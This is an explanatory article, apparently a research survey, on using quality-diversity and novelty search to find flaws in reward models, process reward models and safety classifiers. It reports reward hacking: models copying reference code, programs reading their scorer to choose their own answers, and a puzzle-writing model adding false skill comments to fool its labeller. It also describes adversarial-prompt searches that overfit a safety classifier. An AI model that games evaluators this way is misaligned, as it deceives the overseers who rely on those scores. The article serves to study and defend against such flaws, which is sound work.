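# Finding the flaws of reward models and safety classifiers with quality-diversity and novelty search

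## What an evaluator flaw is and why one example is not enough

An evaluator is a system that scores or labels outputs. Developers of language models use evaluators to train the models, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to block unsafe text before it reaches a user. Every evaluator sometimes rates an output more favorably than it should. An evaluator flaw is a set of inputs that the evaluator scores or labels wrongly in a way that a search can exploit. The usual way to look for flaws is objective-driven search, which keeps the candidates that score highest on one measure and discards the rest. Quality-diversity (QD) search instead builds a collection of candidates that differ from one another and each score well compared with similar candidates. Novelty search, a related method, ignores scores and keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

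### The kinds of evaluator

The most familiar kind is the outcome reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt together with a finished response and returns one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The usual formulation, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also adopts, is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for a query q at

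P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(q, y₂) − r(q, y₁))),

and training adjusts the score r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to write responses that r scores highly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, name further uses, among them filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a program keeps the top-scoring one.

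A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers use it to guide a search through partial solutions, to rank finished ones, and as a training reward. A rule combines the step scores into one score for the whole chain, commonly by taking their mean or minimum. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) counts that rule as part of the evaluator. This makes sense because taking the mean can hide one bad step among many good ones, while taking the minimum cannot.

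Safety classifiers label a prompt or a response, typically as safe or unsafe. Companies run them as filters around deployed models, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) use them to count successful attacks. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the question, the marking criteria and often a correct answer, and writes a verdict. Developers use one when no simple rule can check the output. When a rule can, they write a scoring program, which is ordinary code that compares an answer with the known one, runs tests or times software.

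Evaluators written as code can also have flaws. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Small models earned reward by copying the slow reference implementation they were supposed to replace. A larger model rewrote only the trivial operations and left the computationally heavy ones unchanged until the developers made the checks stricter.

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work. This includes tampering with the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers and exploiting gaps between a task and its checks. The gaps are clearly evaluator flaws, while tampering is closer to a security failure around the evaluator.

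### Why the score and the goal come apart

Cost explains part of the difference. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* that automated rewards have to be cheap at scale, so they tend to measure what is easy to verify, such as a keyword or the right format, instead of correctness.

More data would not close the gap for learned scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier results showing that many different reward functions explain the same set of human preferences, however large the sample. If the better answers in the training pairs also happen to be longer, a reward for quality and a reward for length both fit the pairs, and we cannot tell from the pairs which one the model has learned.

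On ordinary outputs the difference may hardly show. Optimisation makes it matter, and the standard RLHF objective lets one see how much. That objective rewards a high score r and penalises departure from the starting model, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. Its optimum gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the starting model. Suppose the evaluator overrates one response by an amount δ. Compared with training on the true reward, the weight of that response grows by a factor of exp(δ/β) before normalisation. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1 the factor is about 148. A modest error on a rare response is enough to make it a common one.

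Yao and colleagues observed this in a two-billion-parameter model that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their crudest reward checked only the structure of the output and in effect favoured refusal. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose while a much stronger judge model's ratings of the answers fell, ending about one point lower on a ten-point scale than before this training. The judge classed 42.6% of the outputs as reward hacking, though the exact percentage deserves some caution because the judge is itself a model.

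Search over programs shows the same thing without any training. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a language model proposed scheduling programs, and the search kept the ones that scored best. Genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01. Programs that found the scoring routine while running and used it to choose their own answer typically scored above 0.015, and the experimenters ended up discarding everything above that score.

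All this is commonly called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) repeat an established division into four modes in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. In the regressional mode, a high score may contain a lucky measurement error. In the extremal mode, the link between score and goal may break down at extreme values. In the causal mode, the optimiser may raise something that merely accompanies the goal. In the adversarial mode, an agent may game the measure on purpose. They warn against inferring the mode from the symptom, since several modes could explain a score that rises while quality falls.

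### Longer answers, and then shorter ones

Length bias is a common flaw. Many reward models have given longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra words help, and models trained on those scores have become wordy. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

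The oldest of the five models did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but it usually picked the correct answer when that answer had been padded, so it was responding to length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. All five also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. The effort to remove one flaw had therefore produced the opposite flaw in some cases, and it had not addressed the preference for confident answers.

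### Two measures of narrowness

Length bias is a broad flaw because ordinary answers vary in length, so anyone who plots score against length will see it. Other flaws are narrow, but "narrow" can mean two things, and much confusion about search comes from failing to distinguish them.

A flaw's *sampling share* is the probability that an ordinary sample, such as a response the model writes without any pressure to score well, falls inside the flaw. Its *reach* is the share of starting points from which following the score uphill in small changes leads into the flaw. Suppose ten of a million equally likely outputs belong to a flaw. The sampling share is then one in a hundred thousand. If uphill paths lead to those ten from 300,000 of the outputs, the reach is 0.3, and a simple hill-climber finds the flaw in about one attempt out of three. If the score is flat everywhere outside the flaw, no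 uphill path leads to it, and the reach is no larger than the sampling share.

A network can make no errors on a large random sample and still have errors close to typical points. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a network trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a toy problem in which the right answer is always known. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search that followed its loss while staying on the sphere still found some. On the inner sphere, which has radius 1, these errors were an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

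Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this problem. If the classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500, reducing the error share by a factor of 100,000, from 1% to one in ten million, only raises the bound from about 0.10 to about 0.23.

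However, a search can still miss a nearby error if the score has no slope leading to it. The spheres are also far from real data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the bound probably does not explain practical cases by itself. Evidence from a real reward model points the same way as the toy example. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that random strings never outscored a reference answer, while 97.6% and 100% of the responses from two score-guided searches did. These percentages show that following the score leads to the flaw, but they count the outputs of trained attackers, so they don't measure how many starting points lead there.

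A model trained against a flawed judge may not exploit its flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 174,760 ordinary responses to mathematics problems from a small model and found only 19 of any of 14 known types of judge-fooling answer. When they trained that model against a judge that was vulnerable to such answers, it exploited none of them within 300 steps. Exploitation began only after they mixed examples of the flawed answers into an earlier round of training, and it occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. In all 12, the type exploited first was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

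I suspect the contrast comes from the type of verdict. These judges only accept or reject, so a response halfway to a flaw earns nothing, whereas a reward model returns a graded score that can rise step by step.

The sampling share depends on whose samples count as ordinary, and the reach depends on where the search starts and what changes it can make. The reach is also lower when something else strongly attracts the search. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes models that locked into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered the safe one, and neither larger models nor adjustments meant to encourage exploration changed this. A search for flaws can likewise miss one flaw by settling early on another.

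### Who needs many flaws and who needs the worst

Repairing an evaluator requires knowing many of its flaws, because fixing one leaves the others in place and a model in training can exploit any that remain. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a current reward model and trained a small language model to maximize the resulting score. At the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. They then surveyed 30 published repairs of this kind and found that none reported enough to tell whether a bias had been removed or had moved elsewhere. Telling the difference requires measuring the other biases in a model trained on the repaired score, and they proved that no test on a fixed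 set of responses can substitute for that measurement.

Lyu and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked individual flaws by rule. In two runs they blocked the type of flaw that the model had exploited before, but exploitation moved to another type and began only 10 and 20 steps later. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for writing critiques that matched human ones first wrote far too many. After the developers changed the measure, it wrote the same critique over and over.

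Watching a single training run is therefore a poor way to survey an evaluator's flaws, because one exploited flaw crowds out the others. The 12 runs in which Lyu and colleagues found exploitation produced 14 instances in total. Objective-driven search is weak for the same reason, and Shihab and Afrin note that it tends to return many variants of one high-scoring strategy.

One example may be enough for a tester who only has to decide whether an evaluator is fit for use. If the standard is that no wrong answer may gain more than a fixed amount, a single wrong answer that gains more shows that the evaluator fails. This tester needs the most severe flaw, and a long list of mild ones does not help. A long list also does not limit how severe the remaining flaws can be. In a synthetic test by Shihab and Afrin, repairing 96% of the categories left one flaw 62% as severe as the original worst.

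### Breadth and speed

Whether diversity pressure finds more kinds of flaw than other methods on the same budget is therefore a separate question from whether it finds a given narrow flaw sooner. The person doing repairs cares mostly about finding more kinds. Speed matters to both testers, since the worst flaw may also be narrow.

A search that finds more kinds of flaws does not necessarily find a particular narrow flaw sooner. If it spreads its effort over many categories, it may spend less on the category that contains that flaw and find it later. It may also find the flaw earlier, if the score leads away from the flaw and some odd, low-scoring candidate lies close to it. Which of these happens depends on how the search can reach the flaw, and the number of kinds found does not measure that.

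Whether quality-diversity (QD) search finds a wider range of flaws depends on the method it is compared with. Shihab and Afrin gave several methods 45 evaluations per chain of reasoning and counted in how many of 25 categories each found a verified flaw. Objective-driven search found flaws in 12% of the categories, and MAP-Elites, the most widely used QD algorithm, found them in 40%. Random changes and trying every category in turn, which use no guidance, both reached 48%, on a grid small enough to search exhaustively. These figures measure how many categories had a verified flaw when the budget ran out, not how many evaluations it took to find a flaw in any particular category.

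## How novelty search and MAP-Elites work

Novelty search and MAP-Elites come from evolutionary computation, a family of methods that maintain a set of candidates, make randomly altered copies of some, and select which copies to keep. Objective-driven search selects by score alone, which fails when the score is deceptive, meaning that raising the score leads the search away from the best solution.

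### Deception and the maze experiments

A Chinese finger trap is deceptive in this sense. The fingers have to be pushed together before they can come out, even though pulling them apart looks more direct. Researchers call such an intermediate state a stepping stone, meaning that small changes to it lead to something better. Objective-driven search discards any stepping stone whose own score is low.

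*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a picture of a skull that visitors to the website Picbreeder arrived at in 74 generations, though nobody had set out to make it. Visitors choose images they like from a small set, and a program produces variations on their choices. With the skull picture as its explicit goal, the same algorithm failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each, probably because the images on the way to the skull did not look like skulls.

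Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measured the effect of deception with a simulated robot in two mazes. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the nearest walls and four for the general direction of the goal. The search looked for a network that brought the robot to the goal within a fixed time. Objective-driven search scored each network by how close to the goal the robot ended. Both mazes had dead ends that ran toward the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well. In the harder maze, the search had to go through networks with much lower scores to find one that reached the goal.

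Novelty search also used a robot's final position, but rewarded the robot for ending far from where other robots had ended. A third version chose parents at random. The three versions were otherwise identical, and each had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robot trials per run.

| | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Objective-driven search | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
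| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, the score was still useful, since objective-driven search succeeded every time and random selection only about half the time. But objective-driven search took 56,334 trials on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. In the hard maze, selecting by score did no better than selecting at random. (A later passage of the paper gives four successes for objective-driven search instead of three, which doesn't change the comparison.) Novelty search took 35,109 trials on average in the runs that solved the hard maze.

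Novelty search also outperformed objective-driven search outside mazes, when Lehman and Stanley used both to evolve controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from objective-driven search. Lehman and Stanley nevertheless warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

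### The novelty formula and the loop

To compare behaviours, the experimenter first describes each one as a list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x among the current population and an archive of past candidates, and the experimenter chooses k. With k = 3, a candidate whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 has a novelty of 2, and one whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 10, 11 and 12 has a novelty of 11. Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in the maze, which keeps the neighbours in the same order but gives the farther ones more weight in the average.

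The search then runs as follows.

1. Create a population of candidates, try each one out and record its behaviour.
2. Compute the novelty of each candidate against the population and the archive.
3. Add to the archive every candidate whose novelty exceeds a set threshold.
4. Choose the most novel candidates as parents, and alter and recombine them to make the next generation.
5. Stop if a new candidate meets the goal. Otherwise return to step 2.

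The goal is used only in step 5, to decide when to stop the search. It does not affect which candidates have offspring, so a misleading score cannot misdirect the search.

### Where novelty search fails

The archive is meant to prevent cycling. Without it, a population can move to an empty region and then return to its old one, which counts as novel again once it is deserted. A small archive may be enough. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to the 250 most recent entries, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs, with no significant change in speed.

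But behaviour in that maze consisted of only two numbers. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) argue in *BR-NS* that longer descriptions need a much larger archive, and that finding the nearest neighbours then takes a lot of computation. To check for cycling, they propose recalculating the average novelty of an early population by the standards of later generations, then dividing it by the population's original average novelty. This ratio should on average be below one, because behaviours the search has already visited should become less novel. Their own method uses no archive. It trains one network to imitate the output of a fixed random network on every behaviour the search has met, and treats a behaviour as new if the imitation error is large.

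Even with a good memory of past behaviors, novelty search does poorly when there are too many easy ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and objective-driven search in 2, a difference too small to be significant. A robot could count as novel by stopping at a new spot in the empty space, which took no skill at getting around walls. In the original, walled mazes, Woolley and Stanley combined short bursts of novelty search with a person who picked out the promising robots, and this outperformed novelty search alone by a factor of three to four. So even in the walled mazes, much of the novelty that the unaided search pursued was probably of little use.

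The space of possible texts looks more like the open field than the walled maze. A language model can produce new wording endlessly, and most of it won't help find an evaluator's flaws. Pure novelty search is therefore unpromising here unless something restricts what counts as new.

Novelty search is restricted by its behaviour function, the rule that turns a candidate into numbers. A person has to choose this function, and the choice can decide the result. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its distance from the goal instead of its position, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots that ended at the same distance from the goal counted as alike, so the search could not distinguish a robot on the useful route from one in a dead end. Coarse descriptions of position did less harm. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and recorded only the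 robot's final square, the search still found solutions, though it needed about three times as many trials.

In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) object that results of this kind depend on the beliefs of whoever wrote the behaviour function, which makes it hard to judge the algorithm by itself. The maze supports their objection. As *Quality Diversity* (2016) points out, a search that keeps finding new final positions will sooner or later find the exit, so describing behaviour by final position was unusually well suited to the goal. Someone testing a reward model has no equally natural way to describe a response, and choosing features for text is itself a problem.

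### Competition among similar candidates

Novelty search also doesn't reward improvements to a candidate it has already found. Adding a score as a second objective would reward them but bring back some of the problems of searching by score.

Lehman and Stanley met this problem in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), where they evolved virtual creatures that had to move around a simulated world. Selecting only for novel body shapes would mostly produce creatures that cannot move. Rewarding speed across the whole population favours the body types that are easiest to make fast, and the others die out. For example, a cheetah's body is suited to higher speeds than an ant's, so a mediocre cheetah outcompetes even the best possible ant.

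Their solution, novelty search with local competition, scores each candidate on two separate objectives, the novelty of its body and its performance relative to its nearest neighbours in body shape. The second score can be, for instance, the number of those neighbours it outperforms. The search favours candidates that no other candidate dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. An excellent ant can now survive because it has to beat only other ants. *Quality Diversity* calls novelty search with local competition the original QD algorithm.

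Local competition produced a wider range of body types, but its fittest creatures were less fit than the fittest from global competition. When the population size is fixed, each place given to a new body type can't be used to refine the types that already do well.

### The MAP-Elites loop

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) replaced the shifting neighbourhoods with fixed cells. The user chooses a few features and divides each into ranges, and each combination of ranges is a cell. A candidate's measured features are its descriptor. The archive stores at most one candidate per cell, the best found so far, called the cell's elite.

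1. Seed the archive with random candidates, and where several belong to the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Mutate the copy, or combine it with another elite.
4. Score the new candidate and measure its descriptor, which assigns it to a cell.
5. If the cell is empty, store the candidate. If not, replace the elite only if the new candidate scores higher, and otherwise discard the newcomer.
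6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent, whatever its score. The archive is also the population, so there is no separate group of candidates that could keep revisiting the same behaviours, and checking one cell takes less computation than finding nearest neighbours. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) prefers MAP-Elites because its cells are fixed, while the niches that emerge under local competition are uneven and differ from run to run.

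MAP-Elites is meant for problems where nobody can directly build a candidate that falls in a chosen cell. The search has to mutate a candidate and then measure the result to find out which cell it belongs in. Mouret and Clune remark that MAP-Elites is unnecessary when a search can step directly from cell to cell, because it could simply try every cell. This fits the result on Shihab and Afrin's small grid, where trying every category in turn did better than MAP-Elites.

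### A run by hand

Suppose a tester is looking for answers to a mathematics problem that are wrong but get high scores from a reward model. The descriptor is the answer's length (short, medium or long) and tone (hedged, neutral or confident), which gives a 3 × 3 grid. A mutation shifts the length or the tone by one level, or rewords the answer without changing either. The scores below, out of 100, are invented.

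| Candidate | Parent | Length and tone | Score | What MAP-Elites does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (seed) | short, neutral | 40 | stores it in an empty cell |
| B | none (seed) | medium, neutral | 60 | stores it in an empty cell |
| C | B | long, neutral | 30 | stores it in an empty cell |
| D | A | short, neutral | 48 | replaces A |
| E | B | medium, confident | 45 | stores it in an empty cell |
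| F | D | medium, neutral | 52 | discards it, because B scores higher |
| G | C | long, confident | 85 | stores it in an empty cell |
| H | G | medium, confident | 70 | replaces E |

A search that keeps only the highest scorer holds B after two evaluations. It could produce C and E by altering B, but would discard both because they score below B's 60. If no single change to B raises the score, this search stays at 60 however long it runs.

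MAP-Elites keeps C because the archive has no other long, neutral answer. When the time comes to produce G, the archive contains B, C, D and E, so C has a one in four chance of becoming the parent even though its score is the lowest of the four. A change of tone then turns it into G, the highest scorer of the run. G goes on to produce H, which beats E in E's own cell, because H inherits wording from G that the earlier medium-length answers lacked. The archive ends up like this:

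| | Hedged | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short** | empty | D: 48 | empty |
| **Medium** | empty | B: 60 | H: 70 |
| **Long** | empty | C: 30 | G: 85 |

The success depends on the low scores around B. If E had scored 65, the simpler search would have kept it, and lengthening it might have led to an answer like G without evaluating any short answers. Each answer in the archive has an equal chance of becoming the parent, which helped C, but that chance shrinks as the archive grows. Mouret and Clune used a grid of 512 × 512 cells in one experiment. If every cell were full, a particular stepping stone would be the parent once in 262,144 picks on average.

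### Measuring an archive

Researchers usually describe an archive by three numbers, which *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) defines. The best score is the highest score of any elite. Coverage is the number of filled cells, though other researchers report it as a share of all cells. The QD-score is the sum of all the elites' scores. Qian, Xue and Wang also prove that MAP-Elites can be far faster than a score-only search on certain problems.

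In the run above, the best score is 85 and the QD-score is 48 + 60 + 30 + 70 + 85 = 293. Visitation coverage, which counts every cell that holds a candidate, is five cells out of nine (56%). If the tester regards a wrong answer as a flaw only when it scores above 50, three cells pass that threshold. Exploit coverage is then at most 33%, because each of the three still needs checking.

The QD-score combines breadth and quality, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Nine elites that each score 33 have a QD-score of 297, slightly more than the archive above, yet none of them would count as a flaw. Reward models can also produce negative scores, and filling an empty cell with a candidate that scores below zero lowers the QD-score. Users therefore have to shift the scores first, and the size of the shift affects how much each filled cell adds to the QD-score.

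Mouret and Clune also compared each elite with the best candidate that any method had found for its cell, which shows whether an algorithm does well in cells where high scores are impossible. They tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites beat objective-driven search, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on every measure, including the best score. Random sampling came second in coverage, ahead of novelty search with local competition. Mouret and Clune described the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments.

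The higher best score seems to conflict with the creature experiment, in which breadth lowered the top performance. Mouret and Clune suggest that the retina problem is deceptive, which would explain why a search without pressure for diversity got stuck. Where the score is a good guide, stepping stones help less, and searching other cells only takes effort away from improving the best solution. The two experiments also used different algorithms, so the reason their results differ remains uncertain.

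There is some direct evidence that the search used stepping stones. In the retina experiment, most elites had parents in nearby cells, and none that Mouret and Clune sampled had a parent more than halfway across the grid. But when they traced the full ancestry of four elites, the lineages often passed through many distant regions before reaching their final cell. Four is a small sample, though they cite a study in another domain that found the same pattern.

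Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites takes many evaluations, and they propose a version that needs fewer. They argue that elites from very different cells tend to have much in common in their underlying design, so a search can use what the existing elites share to create new candidates. It is uncertain whether this holds for text that fools an evaluator, since a padded answer and a falsely confident one may succeed for unrelated reasons.

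## Deciding what counts as a flaw and checking that it is real

In the run worked by hand, three cells held answers that scored above 50, and each still needed checking. A real search needs this check even more, because it may raise a score by exploiting errors in whatever produces the score. Before starting, a tester has to decide which system's mistakes to look for and how to confirm them.

### Mistakes by the target model and mistakes by the evaluator

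Many searches look for adversarial prompts, which lead a language model, called the target model, to give an unsafe or wrong response. An evaluator labels the responses, and the search keeps an archive of the prompts whose responses the evaluator labels unsafe. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts whose responses a named evaluator labels unsafe. The archived prompts show flaws in the target model if the evaluator's labels are correct.

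A search for evaluator flaws can't rely on the referee in this way, because the search is testing the referee. If a safety classifier gives a text a 95% probability of being unsafe, it may be correct. Something other than the classifier has to establish the right verdict.

A safety classifier can raise a false alarm by labelling harmless text unsafe, or miss a harm by labelling harmful text safe. Raising the classifier's "unsafe" score leads toward false alarms and away from missed harms, so the two errors need opposite search objectives. Reward models make a similar pair of mistakes, overrating bad answers and underrating good ones. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), which uses the reward model to guide a search for its own failures, reports wrongly rejected responses as a separate class.

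| The search is for | It raises | An independent check must confirm that |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour by the target model | the referee's "unsafe" score | the response is unsafe |
| False alarms by a safety classifier | the classifier's "unsafe" score | the text is harmless |
| Missed harms by a safety classifier | the classifier's "safe" score | the text is harmful |
| Answers that a reward model overrates | the reward | the answer is bad |
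| Answers that a reward model underrates | the negative of the reward | the answer is good |

The first two searches in the table try to raise the same score, so a search for unsafe behaviour by the target model also collects the referee's false alarms. Only an independent check can tell the two apart. Missed harms matter more when optimization lowers the score, for example when developers train a model to avoid a filter's warnings.

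### Exploit gain

For PRMs, Shihab and Afrin combine the score and the independent check in one quantity, the exploit gain. Let x be a chain of reasoning, x′ the same chain after an edit, and S the score that the PRM and its combining rule give to a whole chain. Then

gain = max(0, S(x′) − S(x)) if the answer in x is correct and the answer in x′ is wrong,

gain = 0 in every other case.

Suppose the four steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, for a mean of 0.75. An edit makes the final answer wrong, which lowers the last step's score from 0.7 to 0.5, and adds four steps of empty "checking" that score 0.95 each. The new mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.95) / 8 = 0.825, so the gain is 0.075. If the edit had added the same steps but kept the correct answer, the mean would have risen to 0.85, but the gain would have been zero. The gain would also be zero if the solution's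 score were its lowest step score instead of the mean, because the lowest step score falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

Shihab and Afrin use the answer's correctness as a condition and measure only how far an edit moves the PRM's score. If they instead gave an edit one point for making the answer wrong and then added the rise in score, any edit that spoiled the answer would get the full point, even if the PRM lowered its score. The archive would then fill up with ordinary wrong answers.

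The definition leaves out errors that the PRM misses without raising the score. If an edit makes the answer wrong and the score stays at 0.9, the gain is zero. This is reasonable when the concern is optimisation, because a model in training gets no extra reward for making that edit. Someone who uses the PRM to filter out wrong solutions would still care about the error, and could instead count wrong answers that score above the filter's cut-off.

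### Four kinds of independent check

When a task has exact answers, the easiest check is to compare them. Shihab and Afrin used school mathematics problems and extracted the final answer from the original and edited chains in the same way. If the program could not read the edited answer, they counted the edit as a failed attempt. Otherwise, a garbled ending could be mistaken for a wrong answer and inflate the number of successful edits.

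An exact-answer check covers only the last line. It can't show whether the added sentences make sense or where the reasoning first goes wrong, so Shihab and Afrin recommend reviewing a sample separately for these. The check also accepts a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, which a PRM is supposed to catch.

Most safety questions have no exact answer, so testers often use a second evaluator. This adds only one model call per response, but the two evaluators may make the same mistakes. Ulurmak and Kurban describe model judges that favour a response because of its position, length or formatting, or because a related model wrote it. They conclude that agreement among model judges is not enough to validate a verdict.

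*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports this with human labels. It tested four safety judges on responses that language models gave under attack. On the responses that the other three judges all got wrong, the remaining judge did much worse than usual, with one judge's accuracy falling from 59% to 30%. If the judges made their mistakes independently, that accuracy should have stayed about the same. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

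Human labels are the usual standard for such comparisons, but they are expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 2,370 responses labelled in-house and another 4,272 labelled by a labelling service. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most failed, so people labelled only the responses that a first automatic judge had called harmful. The labels therefore can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

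People rated 5,205 of those 6,642 responses harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the counts fit its statement that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises.) On a version of this set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better than chance. They would presumably do better on everything a model writes, since plain refusals are easy to recognise. However, an archive of successful attacks consists of responses that some judge has flagged, so the near-chance result is the relevant one here.

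Human labels also depend on how harm is defined. In that study, a response counted as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. A tester concerned with practical danger would label some of these responses differently.

For factual questions, a stronger model can supply the reference answer. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to find adversarial prompts, with language models altering the prompts and judging the responses. One experiment searched for trivia questions that a small model answers wrongly. A model ten times as large answered the same questions, and a judge model had to confirm that the question was factual and that the larger model's answer was better. Asked about the ship in *Moby-Dick*, the small model answered "USS Enterprise" and the larger one "Pequod".

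This method takes two extra model calls per question and fails wherever the stronger model is wrong. If both models make the same mistake, the search discards a question that did expose an error. The judge can also accept a bad question. In another recorded success, the question was where someone first proposed "the famous equation" for the strength of gravity. The winning answer was "Cambridge", but it is hard to say what a correct answer would be.

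### When the search exploits its own referee

Samvelyan and colleagues tested what happens when a search maximises the score of a model that also evaluates its results. In their standard method, a judge model compares the response to a new prompt with the response to the prompt already in the archive cell, and the prompt whose response is judged more harmful is kept. In the variant, the new prompt replaced the old one if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave its response a higher probability of being unsafe. Llama Guard then assessed the final archives, as did GPT-4, which was not used in either version of the search.

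The variant had the higher attack success rate according to Llama Guard but the lower one according to GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues also read its prompts and found them to be of lower quality. Their explanation, that the variant had overfitted to Llama Guard, is likelier than a difference in strictness between the two judges. A stricter judge would lower the success rates of both archives but could not reverse their order. GPT-4 can also be wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of the variant's prompts really worked.

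Llama Guard's score cannot exceed 1. Once the variant's prompts scored close to 1, few new prompts could score higher, and the archive nearly stopped changing. The standard method compares pairs of responses, which sets no upper limit, and its archive kept changing even after it was full of successful prompts. But a comparison only ranks two responses, so one can rank higher even when neither is unsafe. Counting successes still requires a separate classifier or a person.

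The experiment reflects a problem the team had already encountered. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, quotes Samvelyan on an early version that used the classifier's score. The search produced prompts so unusual that the classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team switched to comparisons, which he describes as more resilient, though he does not claim they are immune.

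A quality-diversity search can exploit errors in how candidates are assigned to cells, as well as errors in how they are scored. Dharna and colleagues also describe ACES, a system that used a version of MAP-Elites to collect programming puzzles requiring different combinations of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each required. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments at the top of its code that listed skills the code did not need. The labelling model copied these lists, so most of the cells filled with puzzles that did not belong there. The developers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

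Simply making many attempts can also exploit a judge's errors. The attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request is a form of best-of-N sampling, and each attempt is another chance for the judge to wrongly label a response "unsafe". *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

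A referee can look adequate on average and still make many mistakes of one kind. Samvelyan and colleagues had four of the paper's authors label 100 responses from their archives without knowing the models' verdicts on the set as a whole.

| | Share labelled unsafe | Agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% |

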